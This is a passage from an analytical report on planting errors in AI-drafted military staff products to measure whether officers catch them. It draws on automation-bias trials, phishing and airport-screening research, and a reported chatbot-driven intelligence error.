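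Their three experiments had 1,372 participants, who each answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. These questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. The choice was random for each question, and about half of its answers were wrong.

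The 73.2% covers only questions where participants consulted the assistant and it was wrong. In the first experiment, participants consulted the assistant on 52.8% of the questions it got wrong and followed it on 79.8% of those, so they accepted about 42% of its wrong answers. Many would have made the same mistake alone, since people without the assistant answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The comparison with unaided answers is therefore more useful than the press figure.

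| Share of questions answered correctly | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment for right answers and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The last two columns include people who had the assistant but didn't consult it. A wrong assistant lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points in the first experiment and by 12 in the unpaid group of the third. Paying people 20 cents and a lottery entry per right answer, and telling them after each question whether they were right, raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. But payment and feedback also improved their accuracy when they worked alone, and the wrong assistant lowered it by 19 points from that higher baseline. The third experiment measured unaided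 accuracy with only one question per person, so the difference between 12 and 19 points could be chance, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the loss of accuracy.

With a limit of 30 seconds per question, participants who consulted the assistant when it was wrong followed it 72.3% of the time, about as often as those without a limit (74.6%). Access to the assistant also raised average confidence in answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although the assistant was wrong about half the time. An officer's stated confidence in an estimate may therefore be poor evidence that she has checked it.

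The wrong answers in this study were ones that people naturally think of themselves, so they rarely conflicted with the reader's first idea, and the only way to check them was to solve the problem. The study is a good model of errors like a fuel total calculated from the wrong row of a table, but it probably underestimates how often people would catch a wrong unit location, which anyone can compare with a map.

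*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. They had 75 minutes to work through six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, which for one group contained planted errors in three cases. That group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group whose recommendations had no planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

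That average probably understates the damage in the flawed cases. If the errors had no effect on the three sound cases, a loss of 14 points over all six means an average loss of 28 on the flawed ones. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger. However, the trial had no unaided group. Good recommendations may have raised the comparison group's scores above what doctors achieve alone, so part of the 14 points may reflect missing good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

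A later trial by the same team tried to make the errors easier to notice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The ratings were averages from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial's design doesn't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the case-by-case light. The light also depends on the other models not making the same mistake, which is a reasonable hope for a planted error but less so for an error that language models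 share.

Jones and colleagues studied how people respond when an assistant argues for a wrong answer. In their first experiment, 123 students each had five short conversations with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and learned the right answer after each one. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the group. In the last, it always argued against the student's own answer to a question the student had been unsure about, and it was right for about half of the students.

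The assistant persuaded over 95% of the students who had always seen it argue for the right answer, 80% of those who had seen it do so half of the time, and 61% of those who had never seen it do so. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, since people who are unsure of an answer often change it. On the last question, wrong arguments succeeded 82% of the time and right ones 76%, but the difference was not reliable. Jones and colleagues found that students who were surer of their original answer were harder to persuade. Across their four experiments, right arguments worked better than wrong ones only on people who were already very confident. Without feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right.

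People were considerably more persuaded by conversation than by a bare statement of the answer. A frozen draft can state that the advance needs 69,000 litres, but a live tool can also defend the figure when an officer questions it. Acceptance rates measured with frozen drafts may therefore underestimate how often staffs accept errors from a tool that answers questions.

### What this suggests about staff drafts

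None of these experiments used the four staff errors that experimenters would plant in a military study, and Blanchard and colleagues note that no study they reviewed varied the category of content within one design. The last column of the table is therefore inferred.

| Planted error | Evidence that bears on it | Inference about officers |
|---|---|---|
| False unit location | Students who were surer of their own answers were harder to persuade, in the experiments by Jones and colleagues | Officers who have followed the operation will notice a large displacement, and someone new to the night shift often won't |
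| Miscalculated logistics figure | People often followed wrong answers that matched a natural mistake, as Shaw and Nave found | A total of 72,000 litres, worked out from the row for a lighter vehicle, will get past more officers than 69,000 |
| Invented doctrine reference | Lawyers filed a court brief with six invented cases, an incident that Ibrahim and colleagues cite | Few officers will look up a plausible reference unless they already doubt it |
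| Missing item | Students with a cockpit aid missed about two in five events that it failed to announce | Officers will miss most omissions unless they have their own list to compare with the draft |

The evidence for the doctrine row is a single incident, which became known because the lawyers were caught. Nobody knows how many others looked up their cases and removed the false ones in time. But looking up a court case takes a few minutes at most, so effort alone is a poor explanation for their failure to check. The lawyers may not have suspected that a chatbot could invent a case. If so, warning officers that references may be invented might help more than giving them a searchable library of manuals.

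The omission row has the best theoretical support, since a summary that leaves out a bridge contains no statement about it for the reader to doubt. To catch the error, an officer has to suspect that kind of omission in advance, for example because she knows that summaries tend to drop obstacles.

I would not rank the four types on this basis, and neither should a study's hypotheses without a pilot.

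Any kind of error can be easy or hard to notice. Officers will notice that a whole brigade is missing long before they notice a unit 100 metres out of place.

### Reporting by type and difficulty

A pooled detection rate depends on the mix of errors the experimenter planted. Suppose officers catch 90% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones. They would catch 75% overall in a study with 30 easy errors and 10 hard ones, but 45% in a study with 10 easy errors and 30 hard ones.

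Pooling can also hide differences between checkers. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) planted three kinds of wrong figures and had language models look for them. The table shows the share that each of two models caught, with an overall rate calculated from the published counts.

| | Dollar amounts (270) | Large numbers (27) | Percentages (49) | All 346 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.6% | 55.6% | 98.0% | 72.5% |
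| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.1% | 85.2% | 95.9% | 75.7% |

The overall rates differ by only three points, but the rates for errors involving large numbers differ by 30. That larger gap is uncertain because it is based on 27 errors, but someone who saw only the pooled rates would have no reason to investigate it.

A report on officers should include a table with one row for each type of error at each level of difficulty. Each row should give the unaided pilot score, the detection rate, the acceptance rate, the false alarm rate on the matching clean items and the number of officers. The pilot score lets readers see whether a low detection rate reflects careless checking or a task that few people could do.

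This format needs many participants. Four types of error at three levels of difficulty make 12 rows. If 60 officers are each given four errors, one of each type, each row has only 20 answers, and a detection rate of 50% has a 95% interval of 30%–70%. If the experimenter keeps two types at two levels and gives every officer all four errors, each row has 60 answers and the interval narrows to 38%–62%. For a first study, omissions and logistics figures would be a sensible pair because they require such different checks.

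## What changes when participants know or suspect that errors are planted?

An officer who knows that a draft contains planted errors will probably read it more closely than she reads drafts at work. Her detection rate therefore depends partly on what the researchers told her and what she guessed. Researchers can say nothing about errors, warn her that the tool can make mistakes, tell her that some of the draft's claims are wrong, or tell her how many are wrong. The table shows how each choice might affect her review of a draft with 30 claims, three of which are planted errors.

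| What the researchers say | Likely effect on checking | Likely effect on willingness to object |
|---|---|---|
| "Please prepare this draft for signature" | She checks as much as she normally would | She may assume that an odd figure has an explanation |
| "The tool can make mistakes" | Little change if every screen carries the same line | She has some cover for raising a doubt |
| "Some claims in this draft are wrong" | She looks up claims that she would otherwise have let pass | She takes a doubtful figure for one of the wrong ones |
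| "Three of the 30 claims are wrong" | She searches until she has three, then stops | She reports about three claims, however good her evidence |

Clean items show whether a warning has made officers more accurate or only more suspicious. Suppose officers who heard nothing about errors object to 30% of the planted errors and 2% of the clean items, while officers who knew that some claims were wrong object to 60% of the errors. If the informed officers still object to only 2% of the clean items, the warning has made them better at telling correct claims from wrong ones, and d′ is 2.3 instead of 1.5. If they object to 10%, d′ is still 1.5 and they have only lowered their threshold. Someone then has to look into nearly three needless objections per draft, compared with about one in every two drafts without the warning.

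Telling officers the exact number of planted errors makes the results harder to interpret. An officer who expects three may guess at the third after finding two, or approve the rest unread after finding all three. Her answers then depend on each other, but the formulas for d′ and c assume that they are independent. A rough figure, such as "about one claim in ten", reduces this problem because she can't be sure when she has found every error. If she also knows that the errors were planted, she can infer that the source papers contain evidence against each one, which she couldn't assume about a real mistake.

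### Lessons from phishing research

Phishing researchers face the same problem. They want to know whether people will recognise emails meant to trick them into clicking a link or giving up a password, but asking people to look for fraud may change how they read. In *Phishing for the Truth* (2013), Parsons and colleagues had 117 people role-play managing 50 emails. Only half knew that the study was testing whether they could identify phishing.

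The informed half of the participants handled the phishing emails significantly better and took longer over their decisions. They were better at telling phishing emails from real ones, but no more inclined to judge an email fraudulent. Participants with formal training in information systems did worse overall, so a military study shouldn't assume that signals officers will make the best checkers. *The design of phishing studies*, which covers the same experiment, treats the gap between the two halves as a limit on how far phishing studies generalise.

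By the same reasoning, a study that asks officers to find mistakes measures how well they catch them when they are looking. It may overstate how well they catch them on an ordinary night shift, when they have no reason to slow down and perhaps no time to. The role play could have exaggerated the gap between informed and uninformed participants, though. Those who didn't know the purpose may have answered a suspicious email because that seemed to be their part in the exercise, while the informed half knew what the researchers were looking for.

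Telling people how many emails are phishing may have little effect once they know what they are looking for. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* describes an experiment that varied whether participants knew the share of phishing emails in the set. Participants performed differently when judging whether an email was phishing than when deciding what to do with it, but other changes to the task, apparently including telling them the share, made no clear difference. Half of the emails were phishing, which is roughly what someone might guess in such a test. Officers told that only one claim in 50 was wrong would have more reason to change their behaviour.

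Studies at work avoid some of these problems. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of a company during their normal work over 15 months. They also added a button for reporting suspicious emails, so they could record reports as well as clicks. A similar button in a drafting tool would let researchers count detections without relying on anyone's memory of the session.

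Employees can also know that their employer sends fake phishing emails without knowing which emails are fake, which is a useful compromise between silence and full disclosure. Most people already know that strangers send fraudulent emails, but an officer has little reason to expect her own headquarters' software to mislead her. She probably starts out less suspicious, so announcing that errors are planted could change her behaviour more.

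### Warnings on AI advice

Many experiments with decision aids give participants a general warning that the aid can be wrong, but the warning often doesn't keep them from being misled. The students in Skitka's experiment were warned and still followed most of the aid's wrong directives. In Bahner's experiment, most of the students who had only a warning missed the aid's first failure.

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested a warning on text from a language model. They had GPT-3.5 write a genuine answer to each of 54 general questions, a version with a subtle fabrication and a version with an obvious one. Each of 419 people rated 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half saw a tag with every answer warning that responses might contain inaccurate information.

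| Answer | Mean rating without the tag | Mean rating with the tag | Recognised as false without the tag | Recognised as false with the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 | does not apply | does not apply |
| Subtle fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Obvious fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

Ratings of the genuine answers, which served as clean items, hardly changed, so the tag seems to have made people slightly more accurate without making them suspicious of everything. But it had no significant effect on how often they chose to "like" or "share" an answer. The equivalent result in a planted-error study would be a higher detection rate with no matching fall in the acceptance rate.

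The experiment probably understates the effect of mentioning errors at all. Everyone, including those who saw no tag, had learned at the start that a machine had written the texts and that some content could be invented, so the experiment compared one warning with repeated warnings. Two-thirds of the answers were also false, far more than officers would tolerate in a real tool, which made the tag's warning unusually useful.

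A similar warning made no measurable difference for medical students. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students received feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that supported the other. They changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without a warning and 15.9% with one.

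The title overstates the trial's result. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The researchers deliberately made every case ambiguous, so no advice was known to be wrong, and the trial couldn't measure whether the warning helped students reject bad advice. They suggested that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning couldn't lower their trust much further. Officers who have come to depend on a tool might react more strongly to a warning.

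A warning can also raise trust. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), some participants took a disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits, and one said it increased their confidence in the information. Others seem to have stopped noticing warnings that always appeared at the top of the page. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) suggests that fixed disclaimers may work best on new users or in short sessions, because people learn to ignore repeated false alarms. A two-hour experiment could therefore find a benefit that disappears after a month of use.

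Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. Measuring only attitudes would have made the intervention look successful.

In most military studies, the most sensible baseline is a general warning that the tool may make errors, since officers will often see such warnings on the tools they use at work. Researchers can measure the warning's effect by withholding it from a random half of participants.

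### Threat image projection

Airports have openly planted errors for many years. Threat image projection software adds pre-recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other prohibited items to the images of real passengers' bags. Screeners know about it but can't tell in advance which bags will contain a fictional threat. When a screener presses a button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was fictional. If it was, she examines the bag again without it. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) reports that a message also appears when a screener fails to respond to a projected threat in time.

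Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system aimed to put one in 2.9% of bags. The study also covered 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who caught a larger share of projected threats did better in the covert tests, with nearly 50% higher odds of passing for each standard deviation increase in that share.

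This result suggests that planted errors can still identify the better checkers when people know to expect them. But screeners found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the projected threats. A programme that screeners know about is therefore better for ranking them than for predicting how many real threats they will catch.

Part of the gap may come from flaws in the images. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners thought that about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes flaws such as an item that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe or a bomb that floats at an angle above a book. Screeners may also have learned to recognise the images. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images each, which showed every item from four angles. A screener with an average workload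 would probably have seen the same item several times in four years. Staff at a headquarters would likewise soon learn to recognise the wrong fuel total of 69,000 litres if it were reused every month.

The airport data also show how many planted errors it takes to judge one person. Psychologists call a score's consistency its reliability, which is 0 if differences between people's scores are pure chance and 1 if they contain no measurement error. (This is a different measure from an aid's reliability.) It took about 100 projected threats per screener to reach 0.7, and Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how this value changes when a test becomes k times as long:

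new reliability = k × old reliability / [1 + (k − 1) × old reliability]

For a test with ten errors, k is 0.1 and the predicted reliability is 0.07 / 0.37, or about 0.19. Officers may differ more than screeners do, which would raise the reliability, but a commander should not rank a staff by a single ten-error session.

A version of the system for staff products would need to log objections to clean items from the start to supply a false alarm rate. The airport's software couldn't supply one because it recorded only totals for rejected bags without a projected threat, and many of those bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. The system's feedback could also mislead officers. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only through projection may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system reports no fictional threat in it. An officer who learns that she has found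 the planted error might likewise stop reading and miss a mistake the AI made on its own.

### Reliance drills

Hunter and colleagues propose something similar for AI tools in any workplace. A reliance drill deliberately worsens a tool's advice to test whether users follow it when they could do better on their own. The paper illustrates the drill's five steps with doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients and military operators who use it to spot hostile activity.

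| Step | Doctors' emails | Military operators |
|---|---|---|
| Decide how to impair the AI | Add a small but medically important mistake | Add mistakes that range from slight overemphasis on a harmless signal to potentially lethal errors |
| Assess the risk | Block all sending during the drill and let doctors suspend drills for urgent replies | Run drills only in a dedicated training environment |
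| Conduct the drill | Alter, for example, one email in 1,000 | Run long sessions in which operators check the AI against satellite data, intelligence reports and ground surveillance |
| Monitor harm | Explain that doctors should neither dismiss the AI nor trust it blindly | Debrief operators and tell them where to find mental health support |
| Correct over-reliance | Tell doctors at once what they missed, and consider a course if many fail | Change procedures, for example by requiring a checklist for AI threat analyses |

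Which mistake to plant depends on the task. If any error would ruin the result, one small mistake is a fair test. If speed also matters, investigators have to decide how inaccurate the AI can be before its speed is no longer worth it. When they can't set that threshold in advance, Hunter and colleagues suggest planting a range of mistakes and treating a missed obvious error as stronger evidence of over-reliance than a missed subtle one.

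The main conflict is between surprise and safety. An unannounced drill during normal work gives the best evidence of how people behave, but someone may act on the false advice before the investigators can stop them. Hunter and colleagues advise more caution where people work under time pressure, face open-ended or irreversible decisions, or have few safeguards behind them. All these conditions can apply in an operational headquarters.

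They therefore say that such drills must not take place in a real-world setting in the military scenario or in nuclear command and control. The fuel estimate shows why a promise to correct the error later isn't enough. Within an hour, the transport section may have copied the 69,000 litres into its own plan, and the next headquarters may have released three tankers for other work. A correction to the original draft wouldn't reach either of them.

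Officers on a training exercise are hard to surprise because they expect the organisers to cause trouble. Hunter and colleagues suggest long sessions to imitate the sustained vigilance of real operations. Long sessions may also help participants forget that they are being tested, though the paper offers no evidence of this.

The paper is a proposal and reports no drills. An appendix outlines a trial that could test the idea on at least 150 medical students, each answering 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions in an hour. The first group would work alone, and the second would get AI advice. The third would get the same advice, plus one or two unscored questions with deliberately wrong advice, followed by feedback. If the third group followed less bad advice than the second without doing worse overall, the drill would have improved its members' judgment of the AI. An optional fourth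 group would get the wrong advice without feedback, to show whether the feedback made the difference.

Drills are better suited to judging an organisation than a person. If one email in 1,000 were a drill, a doctor who sends 50 AI-drafted emails a day for 240 days a year would get about 12 drills a year. If doctors resembled the airport screeners, it would take more than eight years to collect the 100 results needed for a reliability of 0.7. Flagging a doctor after one failure, as the proposal allows, would often single out someone unlucky. A hospital with 200 such doctors would have 2,400 results in a year, enough to compare departments.

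Hunter and colleagues also list ways drills could do harm. Staff may become anxious because they could be tricked at any moment, or may start to reject good advice. Some may avoid the drills by using unmonitored AI tools from the internet. In a headquarters, this could also mean putting classified material into a public chatbot.

### Cover stories, suspicion and gossip

A cover story gives participants a believable reason for the task without mentioning the errors. It can usually be true but incomplete, such as telling officers that they are reviewing drafts for a study of "how staffs use AI drafting tools." Researchers should avoid adding that the tool is well tested. The West Point cadets deferred more to an adviser described as having a long test record, so praise for the tool may raise the acceptance rate.

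Military researchers sometimes withhold facts from participants until an experiment ends. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes an experiment that Dstl ran with American colleagues in October 2025. Medics saw triage decisions attributed to a fellow medic and chose whether to delegate to that person. They learned only afterwards that AI had made the decisions. The scenarios had no correct answers, so the trial contained no planted errors, but a planted-error study needs the same kind of concealment.

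Researchers should ask about suspicion at the end of each session, before they explain anything. The questions should go from general to specific, so that the early ones don't suggest the idea of planted errors. An officer might first write down what she thinks the study was about, then whether anything in the drafts seemed odd, and finally whether she suspected that errors had been planted and, if so, when she began to suspect it. Private written answers are best, because people may hide that they were fooled. *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks* (Distler, 2023), a workplace study with 14 participants, found that those who fell for the simulated attack told no one.

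Dropping every suspicious officer from the analysis would be a mistake, because catching an error is itself a good reason to suspect a test, and the rule would remove the best checkers. Suppose 24 of 60 officers catch a wrong fuel total, and 15 of those 24 suspect that it was planted, compared with 3 of the 36 who missed it. The detection rate is 40% with everyone included and 21% (9 of 42) without the suspicious officers. Reporting the rate for everyone, and then separately for officers who became suspicious before they reached the error, is safer. A group that receives only clean drafts can show how much suspicion comes from the setting alone. If 6 of 60 officers in that group suspect planted errors, that share is 10%.

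Planted errors are hard to keep secret in a staff-college class, because the members eat, study and live together. The Australian video experiment ran at a single academy on 21 August and 18 September 2024. Its participants knew that the labels could be wrong, so the first group had little to reveal to the second. If the errors had been hidden, the second group would have had ample time in those four weeks to hear about them.

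The simplest way to keep participants from tipping off later ones is to test the whole class on the same day, in parallel sessions. If that is impossible, researchers can plant different errors in different sessions, so that a tip about the fuel paragraph is useless the next day. Officers may still hear that the drafts contain errors. If officers are assigned to sessions at random, a rise in the detection rate from 35% on Monday to 60% on Thursday would be hard to explain without a leak. Researchers can also ask participants what they had heard beforehand, and ask them not to discuss the study until the last session is over.

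### Consent, deception and debriefing

In the United States, 32 CFR 219 is the Department of Defense's version of the Common Rule, the policy on research with human participants that many federal agencies share. It normally requires researchers to explain a study's purpose before anyone agrees to take part. An ethics board can approve a consent form that omits information if the study poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done otherwise, and does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, participants must receive the omitted information afterwards.

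The rule also exempts some brief and harmless behavioural studies from most of its requirements. A study that misleads people about its nature or purpose qualifies only if they agreed in advance to being misled. A consent form for officers could therefore state that the researchers will withhold some facts about the materials until the end. This warning may make everyone a little more suspicious, but the comparison remains fair if the group with clean drafts and the group with planted errors sign the same form.

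Department of Defense Instruction 3216.02 adds protections for service members. Superiors may not influence a subordinate's decision to take part, and those in the chain of command must stay away from their subordinates' recruitment and consent sessions. At a staff college, it would be sensible to apply the same rule to instructors who grade the participants, and to keep individual scores from them. 10 USC 980 generally bars the department from paying for experiments on people who haven't consented beforehand. Researchers can hide which claim is wrong, but they can't enrol a headquarters in an experiment without its members' knowledge.

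These protections apply to research, which the Common Rule defines as systematic investigation meant to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A commander who runs a reliance drill solely to check his staff may fall outside the rule, although his officers face the same deception and perhaps greater damage to their careers. Any command that adopts such drills should write its own rules on notice, confidentiality and debriefing before running the first one.

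Under Australia's national statement on research ethics, researchers may withhold a study's aims if no suitable alternative exists and the risk is low. Where possible, they should explain the omission afterwards and let participants withdraw their data. The Departments of Defence and Veterans' Affairs Human Research Ethics Committee approved the experiment by Dobos and colleagues, who had less to withhold because their trainees knew in advance that labels could be wrong.

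Debriefing has to correct the errors as well as explain the study. An officer has little reason to remember an invented fuel total, but she might well remember an invented rule. In the fuel scenario, one draft cites a false paragraph that allows tankers to halt without armed escort. Six months later, she may recall the rule and forget that it came from an experiment. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010, cited by Nahar and colleagues) reported that explicit warnings reduced the lasting influence of misinformation but did not eliminate it.

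The safest precaution is to attribute the false rule to the manual of a fictional army, although officers may check an unfamiliar manual differently from their own. If the study needs real doctrine, the researchers should avoid rules that lives directly depend on, such as drug doses or when to open fire. They should also collect every copy of the drafts and give each officer a page showing the correct rule beside the false one.

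Researchers can delay the debriefing until the last session to discourage participants from telling later ones about the planted errors, but this leaves the early participants misinformed for longer. If sessions run from Monday to Thursday, Monday's participants believe the false rule for three days. That is another reason to test everyone on one day, or to leave invented doctrine out of longer studies.

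Researchers can check whether the correction worked with a short quiz two weeks later. The quiz might ask whether tankers may halt without an escort, among several questions on unrelated rules. If officers who saw the false paragraph get the escort question wrong more often than those who saw the correct version, the researchers need to correct the first group again.

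## Do planted errors stand in for the errors AI systems really make?

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme circulated through the US military. Armed personnel got ready to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which CNN published that September. CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

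### How the false cargo report arose

An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, which had come from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* adds that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

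Press summaries of CNN's story differ on how the chatbot got the signals intelligence. In most of them, the chatbot itself drew on it, but in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed it in. An analyst who pasted in the intercepts could have reread them, while one whose tool retrieved them may never have seen them. In a planted-error study, the experimenter knows which situation each participant was in.

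The second AI step made the false conclusion look official. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes the format as one military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. None of the accounts establishes whether this step also removed caveats or references to sources. Commanders treated the report as accurate, and officials learned that AI had helped write it only when they examined it shortly before the boarding.

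Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the reason the people who caught the error looked again is not public. Perhaps it was the prospect of boarding a Chinese ship. If so, they caught the error because acting on it would have been so serious, and they would probably have missed the error in a report that wrongly described the cargo as harmless. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports, citing CNN's sources, that similar errors had happened before. Nobody has published a count, and any count would leave out the errors that no one noticed.

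Keating says the episode appears to be a textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible, but there is no public record of how often this chatbot was right or what the analyst could have checked. Work pressure is another possible cause. In Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, officials describe pressure on analysts to produce intelligence faster, and several sources say younger analysts are more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny.

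The ship report differs in several ways from a draft in which an experimenter has changed one fact.

| | Planted fuel total of 69,000 litres | Report on the Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | One figure and the number of tankers that follows from it | A conclusion drawn from several sources, each of which may have been accurate |
| Evidence against it | A table in an annex that the reader holds | A manifest and secret intercepts that many readers probably did not have |
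| Rest of the document | Correct, because a second person checked it | Written to present the false conclusion |
| Correct answer | 96,000 litres | Not public, since CNN could not establish what the ship carried |
| Who could have caught it | The officer who signs the estimate | The analyst, then everyone who received the finished report |

An experiment could reproduce the sequence by giving one group of officers the chatbot's wrong answer together with the sources, then giving their reports, but not the sources, to a second group. Suppose 40% of the first group pass on the false conclusion and 90% of the readers who receive it act on it. The error then leads to a wrong decision in 36% of cases. A study with only one stage would measure either the 40% or the 90%, but not the 36% for the whole process.

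### How real errors differ from planted ones

Real errors often share a cause. Suppose an AI tool drafts the fuel estimate using the fuel consumption rate for a lighter vehicle. The total falls to 72,000 litres, the number of tankers falls to eight, and the numbers of drivers and escorts also fall. All five claims are wrong, but they agree with one another, so an officer who compares them finds no inconsistency. If she checks the rate, she can correct all five. Ten such drafts give researchers roughly ten independent observations per officer, although the drafts contain 50 wrong claims.

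Several AI models can also make the same mistake. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, tested models from eight companies on hypothetical military cases. According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, many of them regularly labelled a school in Minab, Iran, as a military objective in satellite images, some as recent as 2025. A US strike had hit the school on the first day of the war. A spokesperson for Anthropic, whose models did worst, said that the tests measured image recognition and not performance in any real operation. The results still give reason to doubt that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes as readily as it would catch a planted error. The article does not include human analysts' results on the same images, so we cannot tell whether the errors came from the models or the images.

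Errors can also come from bad inputs. Keating reports that the strike on the school, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children, probably resulted from outdated data in the targeting system. In the fuel scenario, the annex is always right and the draft is wrong, so opening the annex exposes the error. With outdated data, the draft and its source share the same error. An officer who checks the draft against the source will approve it, and the experimenters would count her as careful. To plant this kind of error, an experimenter would put the outdated entry in the annex and a newer, contradictory report elsewhere in the packet. Participants could catch it only by comparing the two sources and their dates.

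Natural errors are also likely to cluster in unfamiliar situations, where a model has fewer examples to draw on and the officer knows less. Experimenters usually choose where planted errors go. In the invented figures below, officers catch 60% of errors in routine paragraphs and 20% in paragraphs about something new to them, such as a type of crossing they have never planned.

| | Errors in routine paragraphs | Errors in unfamiliar paragraphs | Overall detection rate |
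|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by the experimenter | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 56% |
| Made by the tool | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 24% |

The officers are equally good at checking in both rows. Researchers who know where the tool's errors fall can correct for this by weighting the two detection rates to match, but only if the study included errors in unfamiliar paragraphs.

The errors a model makes may also depend on the length of the document and how many times the model has edited it. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Bubble and the Growing National Security Problem*, an opinion article from a company with its own AI-assisted product, summarises a recent test by Microsoft researchers in which models edited documents repeatedly. After 20 interactions, the most advanced models had corrupted an average of 25% of the content, compared with about 50% across all the models tested. The corruption was worse when documents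 were larger, interactions were longer or the materials included irrelevant files.

If the damage built up at a steady rate, the advanced models corrupted only about 1.4% of the remaining sound content at each step, which would leave about 75% intact after 20 steps (0.986^20 ≈ 0.75). An officer who looked over the draft after each change would have little to notice. Some of the damage may also fall outside the paragraph she asked the model to change, where she has no reason to look. A draft with one altered sentence represents this kind of error poorly, and a draft that a model has edited 20 times, scored against the original, would be closer.

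The errors also change as models improve. The Maritime Executive contrasts older chatbots with recent frontier models, which invent results less often but still make mistakes. A list of invented references and wrong sums would not include an error like the ship report. An experimenter who built a bank of planted errors in 2024 should therefore run the current tool on the same tasks each year and compare its mistakes with those in the bank. If wrong sums make up most of the bank but few of the tool's current mistakes, a good detection rate would mainly show that officers can catch errors the tool now rarely makes.

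### Artificial faults in software

Software engineers have studied for decades whether planted errors can stand in for real ones. To judge whether a set of automated tests would catch bugs, they make many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as "greater than" to "greater than or equal to". They count how many of the altered copies, called mutants, fail a test. The count is useful only if tests that catch mutants also catch real bugs.

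René Just and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 real bugs that developers had fixed in five open-source programs. Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more of the real bugs, even after the researchers controlled for how much of the code the tests ran. For 73% of the bugs, tests that exposed the bug also caught additional mutants. Some of the remaining bugs were unlike any simple change to the code, for example because fixing them required a different algorithm. Two swapped digits in a fuel total are like a mutant, while the conclusion about the ship's cargo is more like a faulty algorithm.

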